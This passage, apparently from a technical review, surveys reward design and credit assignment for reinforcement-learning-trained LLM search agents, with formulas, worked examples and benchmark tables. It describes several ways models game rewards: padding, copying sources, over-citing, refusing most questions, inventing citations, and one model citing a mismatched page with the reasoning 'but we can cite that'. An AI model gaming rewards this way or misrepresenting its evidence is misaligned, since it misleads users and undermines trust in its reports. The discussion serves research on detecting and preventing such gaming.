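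- Connection: starting from the answer, a program moves from fact to fact through the names they share. Supported facts that it can't reach earn nothing.

The rubric score is the share of all the facts that pass every step:

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\text{facts named, supported and connected to the answer}}{\text{all facts in the question}}.$$

Suppose a response states that Northway Ltd repaired the Calder Bridge, which closed in March 2021, and cites good sources for both facts. It scores 2/4 because it doesn't name the engineer. If it adds that the engineer was Mary Holt and cites a page confirming that she was born in Aldport, fact 1 passes the first two steps. But if no cited page shows that Holt designed the bridge, fact 2 fails and nothing connects Holt to Northway, so the score stays at 2/4. Without the connection step, the model could earn credit by naming any engineer from Aldport.

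CaRR's judge reads all the cited pages together, so the score doesn't fall if the response attaches a page to the wrong sentence. It also doesn't fall if the response adds a false claim about something the question didn't mention. CaRR therefore measures something closer to completeness and citation recall than to precision.

Zhang and colleagues checked the judge by hand on ten trajectories. It was correct on 97.7 per cent of 128 names and 95.1 per cent of 164 decisions on support. However, the trajectories came from a model not yet trained on this reward, so the check doesn't show how accurate the judge is once training has changed the answers.

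### The C-GRPO formula

C-GRPO is the version of GRPO that adds the rubric score to the outcome reward. For rollout $i$, the reward is

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)\,O_i + \alpha\,O_i\,\hat{R}_i, \qquad \hat{R}_i = \frac{R_{\text{rubric},i}}{\text{highest rubric score in the group}},$$

where $O_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the rubric score, 0.3 in the main experiments. Because $O_i$ multiplies both terms, a wrong answer always gets 0. Rollouts with formatting errors and those that exceed the limits on text or tool calls also get 0.

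| Rollout | Outcome | Rubric score | Divided by the highest | C-GRPO reward | Plain weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With C-GRPO, the advantages are 1.00, 0.72, −0.86 and −0.86. With the plain sum, they are 1.00, 0.69, −0.61 and −1.08, so training still discourages the third rollout, but less than the fourth.

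The rubric score has the most influence when every rollout in a group is correct. An outcome reward alone would score these rollouts equally, but C-GRPO gives higher rewards to the answers with better evidence. The value of $\alpha$ makes no difference in such a group because GRPO's normalisation removes it.

### Results against outcome-only training

Zhang and colleagues trained two models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each first imitated 832 trajectories from a stronger model, then trained on 2,234 synthetic questions with eight rollouts per question. During training, a trajectory could contain at most 64,000 tokens, including retrieved text. The table shows the larger model's accuracy with a 128,000-token limit on four benchmarks, including BrowseComp, a set of very hard web-search questions.

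| Training of the 30B model | BrowseComp (%) | BrowseComp-ZH (%) | xbench-DeepSearch (%) | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| Then outcome reward only | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| Then C-GRPO | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

Outcome-only training raised the model's BrowseComp score from 12.2 to 16.0 per cent with the 64,000-token limit used in training. With a longer limit, it made the model slightly worse than it had been after imitation. Zhang and colleagues think the model learned shortcuts that worked within the shorter limit but left it unable to use the extra tokens. The number of tool calls fell later in outcome-only training, while with C-GRPO it kept rising after an initial drop.

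One training question shows the difference. Its clues lead from a hospital charity to a city, a bus station and a highway, and it asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The outcome-trained model identified the road from the last few clues and correctly answered the St. Lawrence Parks Commission after 21 rounds. Its reasoning considered Ottawa and St Paul as the city but never settled on either. The C-GRPO model took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited a source for each clue.

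Rewarding a model for documenting every clue can also encourage it to cite evidence that doesn't match the clue. In a BrowseComp question about a spy, one clue was that the spy's husband had blown his cover to a group of foreign officers. The C-GRPO model found a page on which he was exposed to a former acquaintance. Its reasoning acknowledged the mismatch, continued "but we can cite that", and then treated the clue as covered. The final answer was right, and one case can't show that training caused this behaviour, but it is worth looking for.

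Even correct answers documented only part of the evidence. A subset of BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the larger model solved averaged 10.1 facts each. The imitation-only model connected 4.5 of them to its answer, the outcome-trained model 4.0 and the C-GRPO model 5.2. This comparison uses CaRR itself, so it mainly confirms that the model learned what the reward measured. The benchmark accuracies are better evidence that the training helped.

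The next table averages the smaller model's accuracy over the four benchmarks, again with a limit of 128,000 tokens.

| Training of the 4B model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3 |
| Outcome reward only ($\alpha = 0$) | 28.7 |
| C-GRPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 30.8 |
| C-GRPO, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 36.6 |
| C-GRPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 32.4 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$, without the naming step | 34.3 |
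| $\alpha = 0.3$, without the connection step | 31.9 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$, with rubric credit for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

Removing the connection step lowered performance by nearly five points, because the model learned to satisfy single facts with names unrelated to its answer. An intermediate weight worked best, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

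The gains carried over to open-ended tasks. On DeepResearch Bench, where a judge grades whole reports, the 30B model scored 42.0 after C-GRPO and 39.3 after outcome-only training. CaRR would be harder to use for training on such tasks because it depends on questions that include their own clues, and someone who asks for a report on bridge repairs doesn't list the facts it must contain.

### Should a wrong answer earn partial credit?

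C-GRPO gives the third rollout in the worked example no reward, although it documented more of the clues than the second. The third rollout's useful searches get the same negative advantage as those of the fourth, which found nothing. The gate also gives no signal on questions that every rollout fails, where the model has the most left to learn.

But partial credit did worse than every other setting in the ablation, including the outcome reward alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to groups with few correct answers, which are common early in training. Suppose three of four rollouts run over the length limit and get 0, while the fourth finishes with a wrong answer and a rubric score of 0.6. Dividing by the group's highest rubric score turns 0.6 into 1, so the plain sum gives the wrong answer a reward of 0.3. As with a lone refusal, GRPO then gives it an advantage of 1.5, the same as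 a lone correct answer would get, however small the weight on the rubric score.

CaRR is also a poor basis for partial credit because its connection step starts from the model's own answer. If the model picked the wrong bridge and two of the four facts happened to fit it, the response could score 2/4.

E-GRPO, the method from *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, avoids that problem by giving a wrong answer credit for the correct intermediate names the model found. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with it. With the 128,000-token limit, average accuracy was 1.9 points higher than with outcome-only training for the 4B model and 1.4 points higher for the 30B model. With the shorter limit, it was 0.8 points higher for the 4B model and about two points lower for the 30B model. Partial credit therefore does not always reduce accuracy, but C-GRPO beat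 E-GRPO at both sizes and both limits.

On this evidence, withholding partial credit from wrong answers is the better default when there is a reference answer and the partial score can't be used to separate near misses from well-documented mistakes. There is still a strong argument for crediting the useful work in a failed attempt, but rewarding the whole rollout is a clumsy way to do it because it also encourages the model to write the wrong answer.

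### How models game single scores

A score's denominator often shows how a model can game the score. A model can raise precision and groundedness by writing less, because they divide by the number of citations or claims in the answer. Completeness divides by the number of items in a list fixed in advance, so writing more can raise it. Combining the two kinds of score blocks the easiest forms of gaming, but other forms need their own checks.

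| Behaviour | Score that it raises | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying retrieved text | Citation precision | Word overlap with the sources rises | Penalise copying; score relevance separately |
| Citing every page | Citation recall | Citations per claim rise and precision falls | Cap the citations or penalise surplus ones |
| Making few claims | Precision and groundedness | Answers shrink or refusals rise | Add completeness, or a gate on correctness |
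| Padding | Completeness | Length and false claims rise | Count useless and false sentences against the answer |
| Naming unrelated things that fit a clue | Share of supported facts | Supported facts rise faster than connected ones | Require a connection to the answer |

Some judges' instructions favour copying. Zhu and colleagues tell their citation judge that in a fully supported claim, "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical," so a model that paraphrases a source accurately may score lower than one that copies it.

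The negative criteria in DR Tulu can penalise copying only if the model that writes them is given the retrieved text. When Shao and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as the model writing the criteria, they gave it only the final answers because the full trajectories were too long, so it could not have compared an answer with its sources.

A cap on citations can still leave room for many surplus ones. CaRR's cap of 20 pages prevents extreme cases, but the C-GRPO model cited only 4.3 pages per answer in the BrowseComp comparison, so it could have cited more than four times as many before reaching the cap. A penalty for surplus citations applies from the first one, but the judge has to decide which citations are surplus.

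The model that learned to decline almost every question is the extreme case of making few claims. The medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues are the clearest case of padding. A developer would see any of these changes during training, even while the reward rose, by tracking answer length, claims per answer, citations per claim and overlap with the sources.

### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

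A model can also raise its citation count by inventing sources, if nobody checks that they exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training teaches models to do this. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data.

The test used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third concerned well-known sources, a third real but obscure ones, and a third had no real source. Twelve open models from three families answered them without search. Each family included a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and three versions from later stages of training: one trained to imitate example answers, one trained on preferences, and the final release.

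Naboulsi expected invention to rise most steeply for the obscure sources. A model is hardly better at recalling an obscure source than a nonexistent one, so if it invented only because it couldn't recall, it should behave much the same on both. Different behavior would suggest that incentives mattered.

On questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose with training, from 4.8 per cent for base models to 56.7 per cent for the final versions. But it rose about as steeply for well-known sources, so the main prediction failed. With twelve models, the study had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three more models, which raised the chance to 83 per cent, and the prediction failed again.

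Changing the prompt gave the clearest result. Each model answered every question with a neutral prompt and again with one that asked for at least two citations.

| Models | Invented citations, neutral prompt (%) | Invented citations, citations requested (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 base models | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| 9 further-trained models | 34.2 | 73.7 |
| All 4 base models in the larger set | 11.9 | 10.1 |
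| All 11 further-trained models in the larger set | 35.2 | 74.9 |

In the original set, the request lowered the rate by 8.3 points in base models and raised it by 39.5 points in further-trained models, a difference of 47.8 points. In the larger set, the difference was 41.5 points. Base models seldom cited anything, so their low rates don't show that they were careful. One base model from the OLMo family gave a citation in only 5.3 per cent of its answers. The base model added later, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like the further-trained models, and its raw rate rose from 47.8 to 71.7 per cent.

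A third prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The further-trained models invented citations 28 points less often with this prompt than when asked for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The number of citations explains part of it, since an answer with more citations has more chances to contain an invented one.

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they looked plausible. It preferred the final version of a model to the base version in 86 per cent of pairs. This fell to 52 per cent when both answers had the same number of citations, so the preference was almost entirely for more citations. The preference model was apparently trained on examples labelled as base or further-trained. If so, the result shows that trained models cite more, but it doesn't show that the rewards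 used in real training favour fake citations.

Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". Models that have learned to follow instructions may invent sources because someone asked for them. The timing supports that explanation, because most of the rise had already appeared by the end of the imitation stage, in which a model copies example answers and receives no reward. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with and without a citation reward and compare the results.

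The measurements are also rough. An LLM judge with web search decided which doubtful citations were fake, and in a check of 150 citations it found 78 per cent of the fakes. About a fifth of those it called fake were real. Partway through the study, the share of citations it called fake rose from 37 to 49 per cent, and Naboulsi could not establish why. One person labelled all the citations used to check the judge. The differences between prompts are too large for these problems to explain, but the exact rates may be inaccurate.

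Search systems can limit citations to pages that the model retrieved, because the software keeps a record of them. This is a better defence than a penalty. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a passage cites. The model can select only a paper that it has retrieved and that the software has matched to a record in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers. It gets a reward of 1 for the paper that the original author cited and 0 for any other. The model can still choose the wrong paper, but it can't get a reward by inventing one.

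## Working out which searches deserve the credit

A search agent may run dozens of searches before it answers, and GRPO gives each search the same advantage, based on the final answer's reward. The earlier invented question about the engineer was, "An engineer born in Aldport designed a bridge that closed in March 2021. Which company repaired it?" The right answer is Northway Ltd. One rollout goes like this.

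| Step | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Searches for engineers born in Aldport and finds only footballers |
| 3 | Looks up the Penrow Bridge, learns that it closed in 2019 and rules it out |
| 4 | Repeats the first search in other words |
| 5 | Searches for bridges that closed in March 2021 and finds a page about the Calder Bridge, with its designer (Mary Holt, born in Aldport) and its repairer (Northway) |
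| 6–9 | Searches for the bridge's length, height, traffic and age |
| 10 | Decides that Northway only supplied the steel, drops it and searches for other contractors |
| 11 | Reads about Eastgate Ltd, which inspected the bridge |
| 12 | Answers "Eastgate Ltd", citing the page from step 5 for the bridge and its designer |

Step 5 found everything the model needed, but the answer is wrong. If the rollout's advantage is −1, training discourages step 5 as much as step 10. If the model had answered "Northway", training would have reinforced the four searches for trivia. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

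Real trajectories also mix productive and unproductive steps. In *STAMP*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 83.5 per cent of the steps in correct rollouts produced none of the evidence sought, while 7.0 per cent of the steps in incorrect rollouts did produce some. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), which covers agent tasks in general, reports that 65.3 per cent of the steps in successful trajectories made no progress, while 22.0 per cent of those in failed trajectories did. The share of wasted steps depends heavily on how waste is defined. In *ABSeeker*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026) rated only about 4 per cent of the steps in successful trajectories as poor, because they count a reasonable search that finds nothing as neutral.

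To credit individual steps, a method needs a signal for each step and a way to apply it to that step alone. Xu, Xu and colleagues point out that if a bonus for step 5 were added to the trajectory's reward, GRPO would combine them into one number and spread it over all twelve steps.

### Following the citations back

STAMP traces credit back to searches through the answer's citations. Each training question comes with a graph of the hidden names and the facts that connect them. Scoring starts after the rollout ends.

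1. An LLM judge reads up to 15 cited pages and decides which of them support a hidden name or a fact in the graph.
2. Each supported name or fact is worth 0.03, split equally among the cited pages that support it.
3. Each page's share goes to the step at which its address first appeared. Later steps that meet the same page get nothing.
4. The program adds up each step's credit, $c_t$, and caps it at 0.10.

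If $A$ is the trajectory's advantage, step $t$ gets

$$A_t = A\,(1 + \text{sign}(A)\,c_t).$$

At a credited step, a positive advantage grows by up to 10 per cent and a negative one shrinks by up to 10 per cent, but the sign never changes. In the example, the answer names Holt and the Calder Bridge correctly, and the cited page supports both names and at least two facts about them. The credits for these add up to at least 0.12, which the cap reduces to 0.10. Step 5, the decisive search, therefore gets −0.90 and the other eleven steps get −1, so training still discourages that search, but slightly less than the other steps.

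STAMP needs the graph, a model that cites its sources and a reliable judge. Across 200 trajectories, the judge matched human verdicts on 96 per cent of names and 97 per cent of facts.

Crediting the search that first returns a page rewards the model for its query but not for how it reads the results. Xu, Xu and colleagues chose this deliberately, because many queries return no supporting page. But if the model overlooks a page in the results of an unfocused search and uses it only after a better search returns it again, the first search still gets all the credit. Because STAMP relies on citations, it also gives no credit for a page that the model used but did not cite, and full credit for a post-rationalised citation.

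### Working backwards from the right answer

ABSeeker works independently of the model's citations. It gives a language model the question and the right answer. That language model then searches the web to reconstruct the evidence connecting them and returns a list of clues. For a question whose answer was the skincare brand CeraVe, the six clues included ceramides (an ingredient), L'Oréal (which bought the brand) and Eugène Schueller, L'Oréal's founder, who graduated in 1904.

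An LLM judge then scores every step against the clues. Each step starts at 1.0, and the total must stay between 0 and 2.

| What happens in the step | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the right answer | +1.0 |
| Submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

One real rollout on the CeraVe question went much like the invented one. The model linked ceramides to CeraVe at step 22 (score 1.8) and confirmed the takeover and the founder's graduation at step 35 (2.0). At step 56 it abandoned CeraVe for a wrong candidate (0.2), and at step 64 it gave a wrong answer (0.0).

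In the reinforcement-learning stage, these scores take the place of the outcome reward. The program normalises them within the group of rollouts and sets

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} 0.25^{\,k-t}\,\hat{r}_k,$$

where $\hat{r}_k$ is the normalised score of step $k$ and $T$ is the last step. Each step gets its own score, a quarter of the next step's, a sixteenth of the one after that, and so on.

This takes one call to the judge per step, or 800 calls for a question with eight rollouts of 100 steps each. Lu and colleagues report no comparison of the step scores with human marks. The list also allows for only one route to the answer, and a model that found Northway through a register of repair contracts might never come across the clue about Holt. The judge's instructions contain no rule against crediting the same clue twice, so a model could collect 0.8 repeatedly by verifying something it had already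 found.

*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the answer, but measures distance in a graph. Its method, SAPO, gives each entity a score of $2^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of links between it and the answer. In the example, the chain runs from Aldport to Mary Holt to the Calder Bridge to Northway. Northway scores 1, the bridge 0.5 and Holt 0.25.

A step earns the score of every entity that appears in its search results for the first time. It also earns the score of every retrieved entity that its reasoning mentions for the first time, which is meant to encourage the model to use what it finds. The program normalises these totals within the trajectory, clips them to between −1 and 1, and adds them to the trajectory's advantage:

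$$A_t = A + 0.5\,|A|\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the clipped total. A step can therefore get anything from half to one and a half times the trajectory's advantage. Once the graphs exist, the scoring is cheap and adds about 1 per cent to the training time of GRPO.

Liu, Feng and colleagues support the idea by comparing correct and incorrect trajectories. By the fourth step, the correct ones were on average 0.5 links from the answer, and the incorrect ones 2.6. The comparison is partly circular, because a trajectory that ends with the right answer has usually found it in the search results. It shows that being closer to the answer goes with success, but not that each step towards the answer deserves credit.

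### The same twelve steps, scored by SAPO and ABSeeker

The table applies both methods to the failed rollout. It assumes that the model's reasoning first mentions Holt and the bridge in step 6 and Northway in step 10. It leaves out the names the question already gives, which add very little under SAPO. For ABSeeker, it assumes that step scores in the group average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4.

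| Step | Plain GRPO | SAPO | ABSeeker score | ABSeeker advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Useless search | −1 | −1.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2. Useless search | −1 | −1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3. Rules out the Penrow Bridge | −1 | −1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4. Repeated search | −1 | −1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5. Decisive search | −1 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 6. Trivia | −1 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 7. Trivia | −1 | −1.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
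| 8. Trivia | −1 | −1.3 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 9. Trivia | −1 | −1.3 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 10. Drops Northway | −1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| 11. Reads about Eastgate | −1 | −1.3 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 12. Wrong answer | −1 | −1.3 | 0.0 | −2.5 |

The methods differ most on step 10, the mistake that kept the model from the right answer. SAPO treats this step as leniently as the decisive search because the reasoning there mentions Northway for the first time, though only to reject it. Lu and colleagues make the general criticism of SAPO that a signal based on entities can't show whether a decision about them was sound. SAPO also treats step 6 leniently because it mentions the right names before a pointless search.

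ABSeeker also produces an odd result at step 4, where the repeated search gets a clearly positive advantage only because the decisive search came next.

The methods also differ in how much influence they give the step signal. When a rollout fails, ABSeeker still makes the decisive search more likely, while SAPO, like STAMP, can only reduce the punishment. A model trained with ABSeeker therefore learns much more from a failure if the judge is right, but nothing limits the effect of the judge's errors. With SAPO, those errors can never turn a punishment into a reward.

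### Estimating the chance of success

Another approach is to measure how much each step changes the probability of ending with the right answer. Two earlier methods, IGPO and TIPS, do this with the model's own probabilities and don't need a graph or list of clues. After each step, they check the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, and reward the step for any increase. If the probability of "Northway" went from 1 to 40 per cent after step 5, that step would get the credit.

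Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, object to inserting the true answer where the model would not have written it, because the resulting text is unlike anything the model produces and the probabilities may therefore be biased. Lu and colleagues add that IGPO's estimates depend on the model's current beliefs. These shift during training, so the same search could earn different credit a few hundred updates later.

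PiCA uses a separate model with 3 billion parameters as the estimator. Its training data were about 60,000 trajectories, with labels for whether the final answer was right and which steps were "pivots", meaning steps that reached one of the sub-questions or sub-answers on the way to the solution. If $f(t)$ is the estimated probability of success after step $t$, the step's reward is

$$r_t = \log \frac{f(t)}{f(t-1)}.$$

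Suppose step 5 raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, and step 10 lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1. Their rewards are 1.10 and −1.79. Because the rewards of successive steps add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the last estimate to the first, a model gains no reward by lowering the estimate and then raising it back.

Training also pushes $f$ to rise at every pivot, including pivots in failed trajectories, so $f$ is not purely an estimate of success. PiCA also deducts a penalty from the third search onwards to discourage unnecessary searches, and this penalty can grow exponentially. That may suit the experiments, which allowed at most four searches per question. But at the paper's highest settings, the penalty for an eleventh search would be 12.8, more than ten times the reward for the decisive step in this example.

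### Asking a judge about each round

CW-GRPO, from Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, needs no graph, clue list or trained estimator. An LLM judge answers two yes-or-no questions about each round. Did the search return new and relevant evidence? Did the model's reasoning interpret the context correctly? The contribution $p_t$ is 1 if both answers are yes, and 0 otherwise. In a successful trajectory with $n$ searches, search $t$ gets

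$$A_t = A \cdot n \cdot \frac{e^{\alpha p_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{n} e^{\alpha p_s}},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how sharply the credit concentrates. The average over the searches is still $A$. If the twelve-step rollout had ended with "Northway", only step 5 counted as a contribution and $\alpha$ were 1, step 5 would get 2.35 times the trajectory's advantage and each of the other ten searches 0.86 times. The useless searches would still get most of what GRPO gives them.

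CW-GRPO gives every step in a failed trajectory the same advantage. Wang, Xi and colleagues argue that a sensible search may find nothing because the collection lacks the fact or the search engine misses it, so a failure often can't be blamed on any particular step. This is a good reason not to single out steps for extra blame, but a weaker one for punishing a search that did find the evidence, like step 5 in the example, which keeps its −1. In STAMP's experiments, scores on all three benchmarks were somewhat lower when step credit was applied only to trajectories with a positive advantage than when it was also applied to those with a negative one.

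The judge agreed with human annotators on 95 per cent of 97 rounds, apparently the same rounds the researchers had used to refine its instructions.

### Trying again from the same point

A scorer can also find out what a step was worth by returning to a point in the trajectory, letting the model continue from there again, and comparing the endings. This requires a score only for each final answer, but it takes more rollouts.

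*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced Tree-GRPO, in which rollouts branch from shared beginnings. When one branch succeeds and another from the same point fails, training makes the successful continuation more likely from that point and the failed one less likely. The paper shows that, under a simplifying assumption, this update has the same form as Direct Preference Optimisation applied to single steps, apart from a difference in weighting.

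In *BranPO*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the branches near the end because they had found that trajectories often recover from early mistakes and often fail after a good start. In one test, they stopped models just before the final answer and sampled 32 new endings. The share of questions with at least one right ending was 10 to 25 per cent higher than with a single ending. Some of that gain must be luck, since 32 guesses are more likely to include a right answer than one, but the result supports their argument that the value of a search depends on what the model does next.

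BranPO works as follows.

1. The model completes its usual rollouts.
2. The software removes the end of a rollout and has the model write a new one. It keeps the new ending only if the outcome differs, from wrong to right or from right to wrong.
3. If the rollout failed or the question is hard, and no such ending turns up, the software moves the cut back a step and tries again, up to a limit.
4. Each ending gets an advantage based on its own outcome. The shared beginning gets one based on the average outcome of its endings.

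If the software cut the example after step 9 and a new ending gave "Northway", training would discourage steps 10 to 12 and encourage the better ending, without a judge having to work out that dropping Northway was the mistake. But steps 1 to 9 would all get the same advantage, so the decisive search would get no more credit than the steps about footballers and trivia. The average can also mislead because the software discards endings with the same outcome, so a beginning from which one ending in four succeeds can look as good as one from which half do.

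### Why the results cannot be ranked

| Method | Model | Test | Baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | Qwen3, 30B | BrowseComp, accuracy | GRPO: 18.9 | 20.9 |
| ABSeeker | Qwen3.5, 4B | BrowseComp, accuracy | GRPO: 33.5 | 37.3 |
| SAPO | Qwen3, 8B | BrowseComp, accuracy | GRPO: 4.3 | 4.9 |
| SAPO | Qwen3, 30B | BrowseComp, accuracy | GRPO: 14.9 | 42.8 |
| PiCA | Qwen2.5, 7B | Seven question sets, exact match | PPO: about 38.0 | 42.6 |
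| CW-GRPO | Qwen3, 8B | 400 hard questions, exact match | GRPO: 29.9 | 31.4 |
| BranPO | Qwen2.5, 7B | Four question sets, F1 | GRPO: 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Tree-GRPO, re-run for the BranPO paper | Qwen2.5, 7B | Four question sets, F1 | GRPO: 52.8 | 52.5 |

Every method except Tree-GRPO beats its baseline, but the table can't show which is best because the tests, metrics, models, earlier training and search tools all differ. Some agents searched the live web, while others searched a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. CW-GRPO uses questions that a much larger model had failed, and its instructions forbid the model to answer from memory.

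Results differ even where the set-ups look alike. In both the STAMP and SAPO experiments, the baseline was the same 30-billion-parameter model, trained with ordinary GRPO and tested on BrowseComp with the same limit on text. One baseline scored 18.9 and the other 14.9, a gap twice the size of STAMP's gain. The gap is wider for the open agent WebExplorer-8B, which scored 53.7 on xbench-DeepSearch in the STAMP paper's table and 2.0 in Liu, Feng and colleagues' environment.

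Several of the gains are also uncertain. SAPO gained 28 points on the 30B model but only 0.6 on the 8B model, so the larger gain needs replication. SAPO also lost its advantage over GRPO on BrowseComp-ZH when the researchers deleted 10 per cent of the nodes in its training graphs. Raising STAMP's cap on a step's credit from 0.10 to 0.15 lowered its BrowseComp score from 20.9 to 16.3, worse than plain GRPO. Such a small change should not matter that much, which suggests that chance differences between training runs may be as large as STAMP's gain. CW-GRPO's improvement amounts to about six questions out of 400.

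PiCA raised exact match by 12.1 per cent in relative terms compared with an outcome reward alone. Its improvement over the strongest rival method was smaller. For the 7B model, the abstract gives 4.4 per cent and the introduction gives 2.2 per cent, and the results table supports the lower figure. The Tree-GRPO result comes from the developers of a competing method, who had more reason to tune their own method than to tune Tree-GRPO.

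### Useful searches that leave no trace

Step 3 kept the model from following a wrong lead by ruling out the Penrow Bridge, but most of the methods would not credit it for this. STAMP gives the step no credit because the answer doesn't need to cite a page about the wrong bridge. SAPO's graph doesn't include the Penrow Bridge, so SAPO penalises the step more than plain GRPO does. PiCA would reward the step only if its estimator had learned that eliminating a candidate improves the odds, and PiCA's labelled pivots are all steps towards the solution. CW-GRPO's judge might accept the closing date as relevant new evidence, but that would make no difference in a failed rollout.

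ABSeeker is the only one of these methods that explicitly rewards ruling out candidates. A model could exploit this by proposing absurd candidates and rejecting them, earning 0.4 points each time. To prevent this, the judge would have to decide whether a candidate was ever plausible, and the clue list doesn't include that information.

Branching could measure the value of step 3 without anyone having to define that value. The software would restart the model from just before the step and compare continuations that checked the Penrow Bridge with ones that did not. Detecting a modest difference in success rates would require many complete rollouts from that point. BranPO works backward from the end of the trajectory and would seldom reach step 3.

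Some searches help only by revealing what to search for later. Suppose step 2 had found an old newspaper that called the Calder Bridge "the Iron Span", and the model had used that name in step 5. The answer would not cite the newspaper, and the nickname would probably not be in any graph. ABSeeker's discount would pass one sixty-fourth of step 5's score back to step 2, whether step 2 had found the nickname or a list of footballers.

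The methods also differ in how they reward checking. A second search that confirms Northway's role earns 0.8 under ABSeeker, but nothing under SAPO if the model has already retrieved and mentioned every name involved. BranPO looks for redundant steps in correct rollouts that are longer than average, and excludes a step from training if the model can also reach the right answer without it. This saves searches when the first source was right, but when it was wrong, as page C was about the £12 million repair, the second search would have caught the error.

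## Whether rewarding single searches improves the model

Training can add the credit for a search to the reward for the whole trajectory, or apply it only to the words of the query that earned it. Liu, Feng and colleagues classify earlier work in a similar way. A paper that proposes a new method usually uses one signal and one way of applying it, so its results can't show which of the two helped. Huang, Hou and colleagues separated them by testing three signals both ways on the same model and questions.

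### Three measures of progress

They built 14,000 training questions by linking facts from Wikipedia, so they knew every step towards each answer and which passages supported it. One question of this type asks for the dynasty of the father of the man who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. The model has to identify the ruler (A), then his father (B), then the father's dynasty (C). In one rollout, the first search returned the passages for A and C, but nothing that linked the ruler to his father.

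- Evidence coverage is the share of steps for which the model has retrieved all the required passages. Finding A and C scores 2/3.
- Coverage with prerequisites counts a step only if the steps before it also count. C depends on B, which is missing, so the score is 1/3.
- Answer match is 1 once any retrieved document contains the reference answer, and 0 until then. It needs no list of steps, but the answer may appear in a passage that has nothing to do with the question.

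The reward for a search is the amount by which it raises the score above the previous best, so finding the same passage again adds nothing. If the second search finds B, coverage gives 2/3 to the first search and 1/3 to the second, while coverage with prerequisites gives the same total but splits it into 1/3 and 2/3.

### Two routes into training

For the trajectory-wide version, the reward of rollout $i$ is

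$$R_i = r_i + 0.25 \sum_t e_{it},$$

where $r_i$ is the token F1 of the final answer and $e_{it}$ is what search $t$ earned. GRPO then normalises these rewards as usual.

The local version leaves the reward alone. The program compares first searches with first searches, second with second, and so on, and normalises what they earned across the rollouts to get $\ell_{it}$. Each token in the query then gets

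$$A_i + 0.5\,\ell_{it}\,\frac{L_{it}}{|Q_{it}|},$$

where $A_i$ is the ordinary advantage, $L_{it}$ is the length of the whole search call and $|Q_{it}|$ is the length of the query inside it. All other tokens keep $A_i$.

Suppose five rollouts all give worthless answers, and only one finds a needed passage, in its first search. The table shows the advantages without the length factor.

| Text | Outcome only | Credit added to the total | Local credit |
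|---|---|---|---|
| The query that found the passage | 0 | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| The rest of that rollout, including its wrong answer | 0 | 1.79 | 0 |
| The first queries of the other four | 0 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| The rest of the other four | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |

Only the local version avoids rewarding the wrong answer.

Local credit compares searches at the same position in different rollouts, which can produce odd results. If one rollout finds the passage in its first search and another finds it in its second, the first rollout has nothing left to gain at position two, so its second query gets negative credit even though that rollout found the passage sooner. Local credit can also outweigh the ordinary advantage and reverse its sign, which STAMP's formula prevents.

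### What happened to accuracy

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each version and tested it on 3,197 questions from seven benchmarks. Four benchmarks have questions that need several linked facts, and the other three have mostly single-fact questions.

| Training | Multi-step questions (F1) | Single-step questions (F1) | All (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 46.26 | 56.65 | 51.25 |
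| Coverage, added to the total | 48.40 | 57.22 | 52.64 |
| Coverage with prerequisites, added to the total | 48.05 | 57.99 | 52.82 |
| Answer match, added to the total | 48.38 | 57.28 | 52.66 |
| Coverage, local | 51.07 | 57.88 | 54.34 |
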